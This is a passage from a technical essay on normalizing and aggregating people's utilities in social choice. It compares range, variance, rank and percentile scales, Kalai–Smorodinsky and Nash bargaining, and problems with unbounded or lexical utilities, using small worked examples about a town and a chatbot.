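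These failures can matter in practice. Isermann and Steuer, in *Computational experience concerning payoff tables and minimum criterion values*, compared the two sets of minimums in linear problems with several objectives and often found large gaps. Binois, Habbal and Picheny (2021), in *A game theoretic perspective on Bayesian multi-objective optimization*, warn that payoff tables can err in either direction. The shortcut is still in use. *Non-Extreme Individual Minima for Improved Pareto Front Sampling Efficiency and Decision-Making* (2026) defines the nadir point by the payoff table, while noting that other work distinguishes the two.

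### Better ways to find the nadir point

Finding the ideal point takes one optimization for each person. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) explains that no such set of separate optimizations gives the nadir point when there are more than two objectives. Finding the nadir point requires searching among efficient outcomes only, which *Effective anytime algorithm for multiobjective combinatorial optimization problems* (2024) calls "a very difficult problem in general".

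Ehrgott and Tenfelde-Podehl (2000), in *Nadir Values*, simplify the problem by solving versions with fewer objectives. To find Ana's nadir value, we leave her out and find the outcomes that are efficient for everyone else. Her worst efficient outcome must be among them. Otherwise, the others could move to an outcome that is better for at least one of them and worse for none. Since the original outcome was efficient, the move would have to hurt Ana, leaving her with an efficient outcome below her supposed worst. In the example, the disco, the market and the street party are efficient for Ben and Dev, and the lowest of these for Ana is 0, which is her correct nadir value. (If two outcomes are equally good for all the others, we use the one Ana prefers.) The method works for any number of people, but Ehrgott and Tenfelde-Podehl consider it practical for three. With a hundred people, we would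 need the efficient outcomes for each group of ninety-nine.

In a small Markov decision process, we can use the linear structure again. Van Rossum and Dollevoet prove that an outcome of a linear problem is efficient if and only if it maximizes some weighted sum of people's utilities with all weights positive. So we can search for a policy and positive weights together, require the policy to be best for those weights, and minimize Ana's utility. The street party is best if Ana's weight is small and Ben's and Dev's are equal. This search is no longer a linear program, because it multiplies the unknown weights by the unknown frequencies. Van Rossum and Dollevoet also prove that the more general problem of maximizing any linear function over the efficient outcomes is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every large instance. Finding the nadir point is a special case of that problem,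 so the proof doesn't establish how hard it is.

When testing a policy takes a lot of time or computation, we can only estimate the best and worst points. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the policies tested so far and uses it to decide which to test next. In *Budgeted Multi-Objective Optimization with a Focus on the Central Part* (2018), the model simulates many possible sets of efficient outcomes, and the nadir points of these sets give an estimate of the true nadir point. *The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution for many-objective Bayesian optimization* (Binois, Picheny and colleagues, 2019) begins with a simple version that alternates between three kinds of test. The first looks for a higher maximum for some person, the second for a policy that is likely to be efficient but worse for her than any efficient one found so far, and the third for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution itself.

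Their main algorithm chooses each test by how much it should reduce uncertainty about the final solution. This makes better use of a limited number of tests, since an error in an anchor matters only if it changes what we choose. But they tried it on problems with four to nine objectives, and a widely used AI system would have millions if each user's utility were an objective. A developer would first have to sort users into a few groups, and the choice of groups would affect the result.

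We could also use the payoff table directly, rather than as an approximation, by averaging each person's column instead of taking its lowest number. This gives the lower anchor of Armstrong's random-dictator rule. It requires no extra searches, and the average is less sensitive than the minimum to one badly estimated entry. In the example, the street party no longer affects the anchors, because nobody would pick it. The average still has the random-dictator rule's other problems, including the extra weight it gives to large groups of like-minded people.

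### Comparing the remedies

The simplest precaution is for the developer to search equally for everyone, starting from the same policy, trying the same number of candidates and allowing the same divergence. Errors proportional to people's ranges then cancel. If everyone's utilities follow a bell curve under the starting policy, the best of *N* candidates is the same number of standard deviations above the mean for each person, so equal search amounts to variance normalization with the starting policy as the reference distribution. But utilities may not follow a bell curve. If one person's best policy is one in a million and others' are easy to find, she will still seem to have half her true range.

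Giving everyone the same budget can also cause problems when some people supply more data than others. The bound from Aouad and colleagues suggests allowing a divergence of about log(*pM*). If Ana supplied far more comparisons than Cleo, a budget that suits Ana will let the search exploit errors in Cleo's scores. To avoid this with equal budgets, the developer would have to limit everyone to the budget that Cleo's data can support.

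Held-out evaluation deals with the optimizer's curse more directly. The developer chooses a policy using one set of judgments and then measures its value using another. In the example with 100 policies of varying quality, the chosen policy scores 3.5 on the first set and 1.8 on average on the second, which is its true value. But the best of the 100 is worth 2.5, so the estimate of Ana's maximum is now too low instead of too high. The errors in the second set must also be independent of those in the first. Another reward model trained on the same judgments may have the same faults and score the worthless reply at 20 again. If the developer re-scores many policies and keeps the highest new score, that score will again tend to be too high.

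With an upper bound as well, the developer would know how wrong the estimate could be. We can find one for the hall without searching, by counting its good condition as an asset worth half a unit to Ben. A party gives him 1 but uses up the asset, for a net gain of 0.5. A repair gives him 0 but restores the asset, so its net gain is also 0.5. A quiet day gives him 0. No action gains more than 0.5 a day, so no schedule can average more than that. Every Markov decision process has bounds of this kind, but in a large one it is hard to find state values that make the bound tight. A rating scale that stops at 10 gives a bound without any calculation, though often a loose one.

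Loose bounds can be enough. If the arbitrator knows that Ana's maximum is between 8 and 12, the library is chosen under relative utilitarianism throughout that range, so there is no reason to search further. With the same bounds, Ana's expected utility under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution could be anything from 5.1 to 6.5, so more precision might be worthwhile. If the bounds are 8 and 20, the pool is still possible under relative utilitarianism, and the developer knows to investigate Ana's maximum.

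Extreme-value statistics can be used to guess what a search has missed. Engineers use it to estimate the height of a flood larger than any on record, by fitting a curve to the largest observed floods and extending it. A developer could do the same with the highest utilities in a sample of policies. This is reasonable if utility rises gradually from good policies to better ones. It fails for the person whose best policy is one in a million, because a sample whose highest utility is 0.5 gives no evidence of a policy worth 1. If the sampled utilities are a reward model's scores, extending the curve also extends the model's errors.

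The remaining option is to define the anchors over a restricted class of policies that the developer can search well. Han and colleagues do this by taking each group's ideal from the models they allow. For a chatbot, the class could be all policies within a fixed divergence of the starting model. This restriction also excludes bizarre policies for which a reward model's scores are unreliable, so it reduces overoptimization as well as search error.

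Taking each person's maximum over a limited class of policies, with equal search budgets and held-out evaluation, seems the most workable basis for an AI system, because it replaces a maximum that nobody can find with one that the developer can estimate and others can check. The drawback is that the scale then depends on the class. Suppose the starting model rarely writes in Cleo's first language, and only one of its replies in a million is the kind she wants. A search over 8,192 replies has less than a 1% chance of finding one. Her estimated maximum will be too low, which gives her extra weight under relative utilitarianism and a worse deal under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The developer can test for this by temporarily giving her a much larger search budget. If her maximum rises far more than other people's under the same test, the class was too narrow for her.

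## Scales built from ranks and quantiles

If only one reply in a million suits Cleo, a developer will struggle to find her best policy but can still ask her which of two policies she prefers. A rank scale requires only such comparisons. Her score for an option is the share of options she likes less, with each option weighted by its probability in a reference distribution.

Adding up these scores gives the Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. Ana likes two of the town's four options less than the library and none less than the pool. Ben likes two less than the library and three less than the pool. If the four options are equally likely, the library has a total score of 1.0, the park and the pool 0.75 each, and the empty site 0.25.

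If we add the toxic dump, the library still beats the pool by 1.2 to 1.0, and would even if the dump were worth −9,000 to Ana. Changing the dump's probability wouldn't help the pool either, because both residents like the dump less than either building, so it adds the same amount to both totals.

Adding many mild options can change the outcome on these scales in cases where adding one terrible option can't. Suppose Ben is the town clerk and lists two colder versions of the pool, which both residents like slightly less than the original. Ben ranks them between the library and the pool, which widens the gap between those two on his scale. Ana ranks them below both. The pool now wins by 1.17 to 1.0. Under range normalization, the scores would hardly change.

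Rank scores are easy to estimate. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026), which compares language models on several criteria, uses the fact that a model's Borda score is its chance of beating a randomly drawn opponent. A thousand comparisons with random opponents give the score with a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. But a thousand comparisons will rarely distinguish a policy that beats 99.9% of others from one that beats 99.9999%.

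### Percentiles as anchors

A compromise is to keep the utilities but anchor the scale at percentiles. If *q₅* and *q₉₅* are the 5th and 95th percentiles of a person's utilities, an option *x* gets the score

(*u(x)* − *q₅*) / (*q₉₅* − *q₅*).

Some options score below 0 or above 1, and the distances between options still count.

With 1,000 randomly sampled policies, the estimated 95th percentile will lie between the true 93.6th and 96.4th percentiles about 95% of the time, for any continuous distribution. If the utilities follow a bell curve, the estimate's standard error is about 0.07 standard deviations, while the utility of the best of the 1,000 policies varies by about 0.35 standard deviations from one sample to the next. The best utility found also rises with longer searches, from an average of 3.2 standard deviations above the mean with 1,000 samples to 4.9 with a million. Percentiles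 therefore remove most of the bias from searching longer for Ana than for Cleo, though Cleo's estimates will be noisier.

The maximum is sometimes easier to estimate than a percentile. If utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of 1,000 samples falls short of the maximum by about 0.001, while the standard error of the 95th percentile is 0.007.

Percentile anchors also replace the problem of extreme options with a sudden jump at a threshold. The dump doesn't affect Ana's anchors while its probability is below 5%, but just above 5% her lower anchor drops from 0 to −90 and the town gets the pool.

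For a chatbot, the reference distribution has to contain competent policies. If we sample characters at random, both percentiles will fall among worthless replies, and dividing by the tiny difference between them will magnify every error.

### Volume as rank

Alamdari and colleagues extend rank scales to Markov decision processes, where mixing policies gives infinitely many options. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, the same description they use to find people's ranges. The possible frequencies form a polytope, a many-dimensional shape with flat faces. A person's rank score for a policy is the fraction of the polytope's volume taken up by policies she likes less.

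Suppose the library hall gets a tougher floor, so parties no longer lead to repairs. Each day, the system can choose a quiet day, a party or closing the hall. Ana gets 1 from a quiet day and 0 otherwise. Ben gets 1 from a party, 0.1 from a quiet day and 0 when the hall is closed. A schedule gives each option a share of the days, and the three shares add up to 1, so we can draw it as a point in a triangle with one option at each corner.

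If half the days are quiet, Ana's rank score is 0.75, because three quarters of the triangle's area has fewer quiet days. In general, her score is 1 − (1 − *v*)² when her average reward is *v*. Ben's score is 1 − (1 − *v*)²/0.9 when his average reward *v* is at least 0.1.

Both people's rewards already run from 0 to 1, so relative utilitarianism adds them and makes every day quiet, for a total of 1.1 against 1.0 for daily parties. The rank-based rules choose differently:

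| Rule | What it looks for | Quiet days (the rest are parties) |
|---|---|---|
| Relative utilitarianism | Greatest sum of range-normalized scores | 100% |
| Borda count | Greatest sum of rank scores | 53% |
| Approval voting at 75% | Most people with a rank score of at least 0.75 | 50–53% |
| Maximum quantile fairness | Greatest minimum rank score | 51% |
| Proportional veto core | Schedules that no group can block | 29–75% |

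The last rule gives every group a veto in proportion to its size. A group can block a policy if the policies that all its members prefer to it fill a share of the volume greater than 100% minus the group's share of the population. Ana is half the population, so she can block any schedule if she prefers more than half the triangle to it. Alamdari and colleagues also require a small margin, which guarantees that some policy survives. To find one, they let each person in turn remove the policies they like least, up to roughly their share of the volume.

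### Guarantees and computation

Maximum quantile fairness guarantees everyone a rank score of at least 1/*e*, or about 0.37, however many people there are. The proof uses the polytope's centre of gravity, which is the average of all policies. Branko Grünbaum proved that any flat cut through the centre of gravity of a convex shape leaves at least 1/*e* of the volume on each side. The policies that a person considers exactly as good as the average policy form such a cut, so everyone prefers the average policy to at least 1/*e* of the others. No higher guarantee is possible in general, because many people may each want a different activity.

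The average policy ignores what people want. In the hall example, it would close the building a third of the time. Alamdari and colleagues therefore search for the highest score that everyone can reach at once, which is 0.76 in the example. Once they know the average reward each person needs for a given score, they can use a linear program to check whether any policy gives everyone that much. The resulting policy's Borda total is also at least that score times the greatest possible total.

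The other voting rules are harder to compute. Finding a policy that is optimal for as many people as possible is NP-hard, and so is finding a rough approximation. Approval voting is NP-hard when the required score is above 7/8, but easy when it is at most 1/*e*, because a single policy can then satisfy everybody. The complexity of the Borda count was still unknown in 2024. In practice, Alamdari and colleagues handle these rules with mixed-integer programs, which combine linear conditions with yes-or-no variables.

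They tested the rules on a simulation of five warehouses and an inspector who can visit one at a time. The simulation had 243 states and six actions, and they estimated the rank scores from 500,000 random policies. People cared about different warehouses. They compared the rules by the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone does equally well. With ten people, it was 0.06 for maximum quantile fairness, 0.10 for the Borda count, 0.20 for maximizing the sum of the raw rewards, and 0.21 for maximizing the smallest raw reward.

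These results are good evidence against using raw rewards, but they aren't evidence that ranks are better than ranges. The simulation multiplied each person's penalties by a random factor, which range normalization would also have removed. Neither relative utilitarianism nor the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution was tested. The Gini index was calculated from range-normalized rewards, which the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution directly aims to equalize.

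Alamdari and colleagues thought their methods would need better algorithms to go beyond thousands of people, states and actions. They also expected that people could still gain by misreporting their rankings.

### Kalai–Smorodinsky with ranks

Maximum quantile fairness uses the same criterion as a method that Binois and colleagues proposed in 2019. They wanted a version of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution that wouldn't change if someone measured an objective on, say, a logarithmic scale, so they replaced each objective with its rank score and maximized the smallest score. They call this the solution in copula space, after the copula, a function that describes how several quantities vary together once each is converted to ranks. The ideal point is known in advance because everyone's best possible rank is the same. The worst rank can serve as the lower anchor.

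In one example with two objectives and 5,000 options, the rank-based solution is an option that ranks about 1,200th best on each objective. Taking the logarithm of one objective changes the ordinary Kalai–Smorodinsky solution but not the rank-based one.

Each test of an option may take half an hour, so the search again picks the test that should most reduce uncertainty about the solution. To measure that uncertainty, it fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process to the results so far for each objective, uses the models to generate many plausible versions of the objectives, and checks how much the solution varies between versions. To calculate ranks, it must also predict results for a large random sample of ordinary options, which in one setting raised the computing time per step from 33 to 114 seconds.

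They tried the search on four problems:

- On two artificial problems, with four and six objectives, the search came closer to the known solution than simpler methods did, with and without ranks.
- The third problem was to tune a neural network that reads handwritten digits, with eight objectives covering accuracy, error and speed. The ordinary solution favoured faster networks. The rank version favoured more accurate ones, because many networks had similarly low errors and a small loss of accuracy cost many places.
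- The fourth was to match a simulation of a building's occupants to nine target values. Of 400 tested settings, only 55 were dominated. The search improved the ordinary solution more than the rank version, which had perhaps started from a very good setting.

The true solutions to the last two problems are unknown. The neural network example shows that the two scales can disagree in practice, but which network is better depends on how much a little extra accuracy is worth, and ranks don't measure that.

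### Lost strength of preference

In principle, a complete ranking contains strength of preference. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that if two utility functions rank all policies the same way, including random mixtures, each is a positive affine transformation of the other. The information is lost when we turn a position in the ranking into a share of volume. For Ana, going from no quiet days to half is worth the same as going from half to all, but on the rank scale the first step adds 0.75 and the second adds 0.25.

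This explains why the Borda count prefers a mixed schedule in the hall. The mix scores 1.53, while a schedule of only quiet days scores 1.1 and one of only parties scores 1.0. Like the Kalai–Smorodinsky lottery, this choice conflicts with Harsanyi's axioms. It comes from the shape of the triangle, not from anything Ana or Ben cares about, though someone who wants compromises may welcome it. With ten activities instead of three, a schedule with half quiet days would beat 99.8% of the alternatives for Ana, so giving her more quiet days would add almost nothing to the score.

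Pearce's kindergarten example shows how serious the loss can be. In it, *x* gives four children an extra toy each, and *y* saves a fifth child's life. Under range normalization, *y* won once we added options in which each of the other four dies. Suppose the fifth child gets one toy more under these options than under *y*. On a rank scale, each child then has one step between *x* and *y*, so *x* still wins by 4 to 1. Ignoring how bad the worst option is keeps the dump from determining the town's choice, but it also gives the fifth child's death no more weight than the loss of a toy.

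### Equal volume depends on the description

The volumes depend on how we describe the policies, so giving equal weight to equal volumes is not neutral. Suppose the system's records distinguish parties with red balloons from parties with blue ones, and nobody cares about the colour. The triangle becomes a tetrahedron, and schedules with many parties fill a larger share of it. The Borda count now chooses quiet days 35% of the time instead of 53%. Nobody's range changes, so relative utilitarianism still makes every day quiet.

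Binois and colleagues discuss a similar effect. Suppose each option is a number *x* between 0 and 1. If we draw *x* uniformly at random, half the options lie below 0.5. If we instead draw a number uniformly and square it to get *x*, half lie below 0.25. They reply that redescribing the options affects every objective at once, so it is hard to favour one of them on purpose. Doing so would require putting more probability near that objective's best option, which nobody knows before the search. In their example with two objectives, eight quite different distributions gave similar solutions. The reply is weaker for a chatbot, because its developer often has a good idea of which answers a particular group will like.

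Later work makes the choice of distribution explicit. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) look for a statement that a divided population can accept. A language model generates the candidate statements, and its probabilities replace volume in the proportional veto core. Their algorithm samples a set of statements, then repeatedly picks a random voter and removes the statement that voter likes least, until one remains. The number of samples needed doesn't depend on the number of voters but grows with 1/*ε*², where *ε* is the extra margin a group needs to block a statement. No algorithm can do much better. For a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, their formula gives about 10,800 statements.

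Far fewer were enough in their simulations, which used 100 voters and 100 statements on each of six political topics. With 20 of each, a veto method chose statements that needed an average margin below 0.002. The Borda count did second best, and choosing the statement with the most first-place rankings did worse than picking one at random. A language model simulated the voters and wrote their statements, so the results don't show whether real groups would accept the chosen statements.

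Chooi and colleagues call the distribution a yardstick and say that voters must find it broadly acceptable. Suppose the options are all numbers from 0 to 1, 99 voters like only 0, and one voter likes only 1. A uniform distribution gives both numbers zero probability, so a rule based on it can ignore them and choose something nobody likes. Chooi and colleagues suggest giving more probability to options that give people more utility, after scaling each person's utilities to add up to 1. Sen offered this scale as a rival to range normalization. It would make the distribution more relevant, but we would again need people's utilities and a reason to prefer one common scale to another. Ranks were supposed to make both unnecessary.

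## Utilities with no best or worst outcome

Ranks and percentiles exist for any set of utilities. Range normalization and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution require a best attainable utility for each person, and often a worst one. Not everyone's utilities have a best or worst value, and Hausman's argument for the zero-one rule covers only people whose utilities are bounded.

Suppose Finn moves to the town. Each tree the town plants is worth one unit to him, no matter how many trees it already has. Whether his utilities can be put on a common scale with other people's depends on how many trees are possible and on what else he cares about.

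| Case | Example | Range normalization | Variance normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bound | Each tree is worth 1, and any number is possible | Weight falls to zero in the limit | Variance may be infinite |
| Bound never reached | *n* trees are worth *n*/(*n* + 100) | Works if the limit, 1, replaces the maximum | Variance is finite |
| Bounded only by what is feasible | Each tree is worth 1, and there is room for 500 | Weight is 1/500 and changes with the land available | Variance is finite and changes with the land available |
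| Lexical value | No number of trees makes up for a dump | Ordinary wishes get no weight | Ordinary wishes get no weight if a dump has any real probability |

### No bound

The council has to choose between ten trees and a flower bed for the library's lawn. The trees are worth 10 to Finn, and the flower bed is worth 1 to Ben, which is a hundredth of his range. If we treat 1,000 trees as Finn's maximum, the ten trees also count for a hundredth and the two plans tie. If we treat a million trees as his maximum, they count for 0.00001 and the council chooses the flower bed. Finn's utility has no maximum, and his weight approaches zero as the maximum we assign him grows. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) derives relative utilitarianism from a weakened independence axiom that Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution both satisfy, but the derivation sets everyone's highest attainable utility to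 1, so it doesn't apply to Finn.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution has a different problem. Given any lottery between the pool and a large number of trees, we can halve the chance of the trees and triple their number, which is better for both Ben and Finn. The only efficient outcome is therefore the pool for certain, which gives Finn nothing.

Variance normalization works without a maximum but requires a finite variance. The best-known gamble without a finite variance is the St Petersburg game, which Daniel Bernoulli discussed in 1738. Tarsney describes it in *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) as a ticket that pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. If policies drawn from the reference distribution give Finn 2, 4, 8 or more trees with these probabilities, his mean and variance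 are infinite and he has no score.

A developer who estimates the variance from a sample could easily miss this, because every sample has a finite variance. If she draws 1,000 policies, there is a 38% chance that none gives Finn more than 1,024 trees, and the estimated standard deviation will then be around 40. There is also a 22% chance that at least one policy gives him 8,192 trees or more, which pushes the estimate above 250. So two developers following the same procedure could give Finn weights that differ by a factor of six. Drawing more policies doesn't help, since a sample a hundred times as large typically gives an estimate about ten times as large.

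The Cauchy distribution, a symmetric curve with very heavy tails, has no mean. The average of a million draws from it varies exactly as much as a single draw.

Percentile anchors still work in both examples. In the St Petersburg case, Finn's 5th percentile is 2 trees and his 95th is 32, so each tree counts for 1/30. But this creates the opposite problem for his neighbours. A policy that plants three million trees scores 100,000 for Finn, and nothing Ana and Ben want can outweigh it. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of that many trees scores 100.

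Moral theories can swamp each other in the same way. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* gives the example of "exponential utilitarianism", which multiplies average utility by two to the power of the population. When one option creates ten thousand people, this theory determines the choice however little credence it has. So on an unbounded scale, any person or theory with positive weight determines the choice whenever enough is at stake, and only zero weight prevents this.

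### A bound that no policy reaches

Finn's upper anchor is easier to set if *n* trees are worth *n*/(*n* + 100) to him. We can use 1 as the anchor because the value approaches 1 as *n* grows, even though it never reaches it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt similarly define a theory's worst point as a limit that the available options need not reach.

The random-dictator rule requires a specific policy, though, and Finn has no best one. We could pick a policy that is nearly best for him. A million trees and two million are both worth more than 0.999 to him, but Ana may care a great deal which we pick, because her lower anchor depends on what Finn would do as dictator.

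### Lexical values

Suppose Ana thinks a dump is so bad that she would not accept any risk of it, however small, to get the park instead of the pool. A value is lexical if no finite amount of another good can outweigh it. Moral theories with absolute prohibitions, like the one that forbade Sophie to lie, often have this structure.

Ana now violates the continuity axiom. Her range-normalized score for an option is the lowest chance of getting the park, rather than the dump, that she would accept in place of that option. She would give up the pool only if she were certain to get the park, so the pool scores 1, as do the library and the park. The pool therefore wins under relative utilitarianism with a total of 2.0, even though it is Ana's least favourite project. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also picks the pool, because Ana and Ben both seem to have everything they want.

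We can't fix this by giving the dump a utility of minus infinity. *Surreal Decisions* (2021) gives examples of the problems with ordinary infinity. A coin toss between infinite utility and zero has the same expected utility as a toss between infinite utility and 10,000, although the second is clearly better. A toss between infinite utility and infinite disutility has no defined expected utility.

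Some number systems include infinite quantities of different sizes, and *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* uses one to represent outcomes that are infinitely preferable to others. We can represent Ana's preferences this way, but her preference for the library over the pool is still an infinitely small part of her range.

We could instead compare options in two stages, first by the risk of a dump and then, among options with equal risk, by everything else. But almost every decision changes that risk slightly. If painting a bench green rather than red raised the chance of a dump by one in a trillion, the town would have to choose red whatever anyone thought of the colours. Rank scores avoid both extremes because they don't depend on how much worse the dump is.

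### Arguments about bounded utility

Perhaps nobody's utilities should be unbounded. One argument is that expected utility stops making sense if they are. For example, *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) points out that a 50% chance of playing the St Petersburg game has the same infinite expected value as playing it for certain.

A game can have infinite value for Finn even if each extra tree matters less to him than the last. If his utility grows with the logarithm of the number of trees, the original game has a finite value for him, but a game whose prizes grow fast enough has an infinite one. In 1934, Karl Menger concluded from games like this that utility must be bounded.

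*Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* derives a contradiction without assuming a utility function. Suppose Finn faces a lottery with a 1/2 chance of no trees, 1/4 of one tree, 1/8 of three, 1/16 of nine, and so on. We replace each prize with a coin toss between nothing and the next larger prize. For example, instead of one tree, he gets a toss between nothing and three trees. He prefers each toss to the prize it replaces, so he should prefer the new lottery. But the new lottery also has a 1/2 chance of nothing, 1/4 of one tree, 1/8 of three, and so on, so it is the same as the original.

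The proof assumes that improving infinitely many prizes at once improves the lottery. Several readers of the post rejected this assumption or proposed allowing only lotteries in which extreme outcomes are sufficiently improbable. The post's author replied that our beliefs about how many happy people there could be already resemble a St Petersburg game. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method doesn't require lotteries with infinitely many prizes, so its axioms alone don't rule out Finn's preferences. Arrow's 1970 theorem that utility must be bounded, which *Relative Net Utility and the Saint Petersburg Paradox* (2019) cites, needs stronger conditions.

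Robert Aumann had a more intuitive argument against unbounded utility. If utility is unbounded, then for any tiny probability there is some prize so good that a person would give up a long and happy life for that chance of winning it, and die if they lost. Aumann found this very unreasonable. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* notes that his argument doesn't apply to someone for whom a long and happy life itself has infinite utility.

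But bounded utility has odd consequences too. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for ten years with a probability of 0.999, then a hundred with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, her chance of living through the night is below one in 10²¹.

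Someone who will always accept a tiny extra risk for a large enough increase in the prize is "reckless", and someone who at some point refuses, however large the increase, is "timid". Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory must be reckless, be timid, or deny that "better than" is transitive. If we rank prospects by expected value, a theory is timid if value has an upper bound and reckless if it doesn't. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that the value of extra years of happy life has an upper limit. They doubt even more that there is a limit to how bad suffering can be, since another year of misery doesn't seem to matter less after many others.

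These arguments give Finn a reason to reconsider his preferences, but they don't entitle the council to decide that he doesn't want more trees. The council can still choose not to count his wish for a billionth tree in a shared decision.

### Resources and the size of the universe

The council may not have to go that far. The town has room for only 500 trees, so Finn's attainable range is 500. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) similarly argues that we don't need a bound on the utility of wealth if wealth itself is bounded. The same reply kept Cleo from losing the park because of her extinct butterfly. But if a farmer offers the town land for another 4,500 trees, Finn's range grows to 5,000 and his weight falls to a tenth of what it was, even in decisions that have nothing to do with the new land.

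For total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize the sum of everyone's well-being, the "land" is the whole accessible universe. A reader of *Best utility normalisation method to date?* asked what happens if we set this view's scale while unsure how big the universe is and then learn its size.

Suppose that, by total utilitarianism's measure, the most good we could achieve is 1 in a small world and 1,000,000 in a large one, and the two worlds are equally likely. The theory's expected range is 500,000.5. Dividing by that number makes its stakes about 0.000002 in the small world and 2 in the large one. Suppose we weigh it equally against a local view that counts only help to people nearby, by whose measure we can achieve at most 1 in either world. Total utilitarianism then has almost no influence in the small world, but in the large one it outweighs the local view when the two directly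 conflict.

Armstrong considered normalizing separately within each world. Total utilitarianism's stakes would then be 1 in both, so the discovery wouldn't change its influence. But he noticed that this changes how the view compares one world with the other, since a unit of good counts a million times less in the large world. Suppose that before learning the world's size, we can take an action that achieves 0.5 more in the small world and 400,000 less in the large one. On the local view, acting and not acting are equally good. On the separate scales, the action gains 0.25 in expectation and loses 0.2, so we should take it. But the expected loss according to total utilitarianism is about 200,000, so taking the action violates the Pareto condition.

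Separate scales are also wasteful when the views could trade. Suppose each world has a budget, and the good done on each view is proportional to that view's share of the money. With separate scales and equal weights, every division of a budget has the same total, so an even split seems reasonable. The table compares the even split with two plans made before anyone knows the world's size. The last two columns give each view's expected good as a fraction of the most it could be.

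| Plan | Total utilitarianism's share in the small world | Its share in the large world | Total utilitarianism expects | The local view expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split in each world | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Greatest sum on the fixed scale | 0% | 100% | Almost 100% | 50% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky over the whole plan | 0% | 67% | 67% | 67% |

Beforehand, the fixed scale is better than an even split for total utilitarianism and no worse for the local view. The Kalai–Smorodinsky plan is better for both. So the swing in influence that seemed to be a flaw also makes a good bargain possible.

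But perhaps nobody made the bargain. *Beyond Astronomical Waste* describes a total utilitarian who reasons that she should have traded influence in our universe for influence in larger ones, and should therefore act as if she had, but it grants that she may reject this argument. Two people who agree on a scale before they know the facts can hold each other to it. But if the world's size was already known when they met, the person who gets nothing can fairly say that she never had a chance to win.

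The fixed scale is also very sensitive to improbable worlds. If the large world has a probability of one in a million, total utilitarianism's expected range is about 2, which halves its stakes in the small world. If worlds with a reach of 2, 4, 8 and so on have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the expected range is infinite, and the view has no weight in any world. Counting only attainable outcomes therefore doesn't always solve the problem, even if every possible universe is finite.

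### Caps, curves and ignored chances

A simple remedy is truncation, where the council counts Finn's first 1,000 trees and ignores the rest. This gives him a definite weight, but the weight depends on the cap, and a cap of 10,000 would give him a tenth as much. Truncation also distorts his attitude to risk. Finn prefers an even chance of 5,000 trees or none to 1,000 for certain, but with the cap, the gamble counts for only half as much as the sure thing. If nobody else cares which is chosen, the council would still choose the sure thing, against Finn's preference.

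A smooth curve such as *n*/(*n* + 100) still ranks more trees above fewer. But only a positive affine transformation leaves someone's preferences between lotteries unchanged, and this curve isn't one. Finn prefers an even chance of 1,000 trees or none to 100 trees for certain, but the curve gives the gamble a value of 0.45 and the certain 100 trees a value of 0.5.

Beckstead and Thomas raise another problem for bounded value, which is that distant events we can't influence may change what we should do. If the curve counts every tree in the world, Finn's say in the town would depend on forests he has never seen, because ten more trees are worth 0.09 when there are no others but about a billionth when there are already a million.

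We could also ignore very improbable outcomes. If we ignore chances below one in a thousand in the St Petersburg example, Finn's mean is 9 trees and his standard deviation is about 31. With a threshold of one in a million, his mean rises to 19, but his standard deviation rises to about 1,024, which cuts his weight to a thirty-third of what it was. So this remedy makes the variance finite, but its size depends on the threshold we choose. It also doesn't help with a policy that would plant a billion trees for certain.

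*Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* adds that ignoring small chances can reverse preferences. Suppose we ignore chances below 1%, and Finn prefers a 1.5% chance of 1,000 trees to one tree for certain. If a coin toss first decides whether he gets anything, his options become a 0.75% chance of 1,000 trees and a 50% chance of one tree. We now ignore the chance of 1,000 trees, so he prefers the 50% chance of one tree.

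Tarsney proposes avoiding expected values when they cause trouble and ruling out an option only if another stochastically dominates it, meaning that the other option gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some. This rule permits both 100 units for certain and a free St Petersburg ticket. It is reasonable for one person choosing a gamble, but it doesn't give the council a unit for comparing Finn with Ben.

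### Bargaining without an ideal point

Nash's rule maximizes the product of people's gains over the disagreement point, so it doesn't require specifying Finn's best outcome. If the choice is between the pool and *N* trees, and the worst outcomes serve as the disagreement point, the rule selects a fair coin toss whether *N* is ten or ten billion, so Finn's preferences are neither ignored nor decisive.

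The rule still needs a bounded set of options. *2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games* (2009) states Nash's theorem for compact sets, meaning sets that are bounded and include their limits, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also assume boundedness. If Finn could have any number of trees, offering more trees in a coin toss against the pool would always increase the product, so there would be no solution.

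Greaves and Cotton-Barratt examine how well the rule resists fanaticism, in which a small probability of enormous value dictates a decision. In one of their examples, Heiyau is almost sure that insects aren't sentient, but there are so many insects that she devotes nearly all her time and money to them. Their version of Nash's rule raises each theory's gain to the power of that theory's probability. When there are two options and the worst outcomes are the disagreement point, the option preferred by a theory with a probability of 1% has a 1% chance of being chosen, however high the stakes are according to that theory.

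With a different disagreement point, the unlikely theory can still determine the outcome alone. Suppose the likely theory assigns a utility of 1 to option A, 0 to option B and −200 to disagreement, while the unlikely theory assigns 1 to B and 0 to both A and disagreement. Nash's rule then picks B with certainty, because disagreement is so much worse than either option on the likely theory's utilities.

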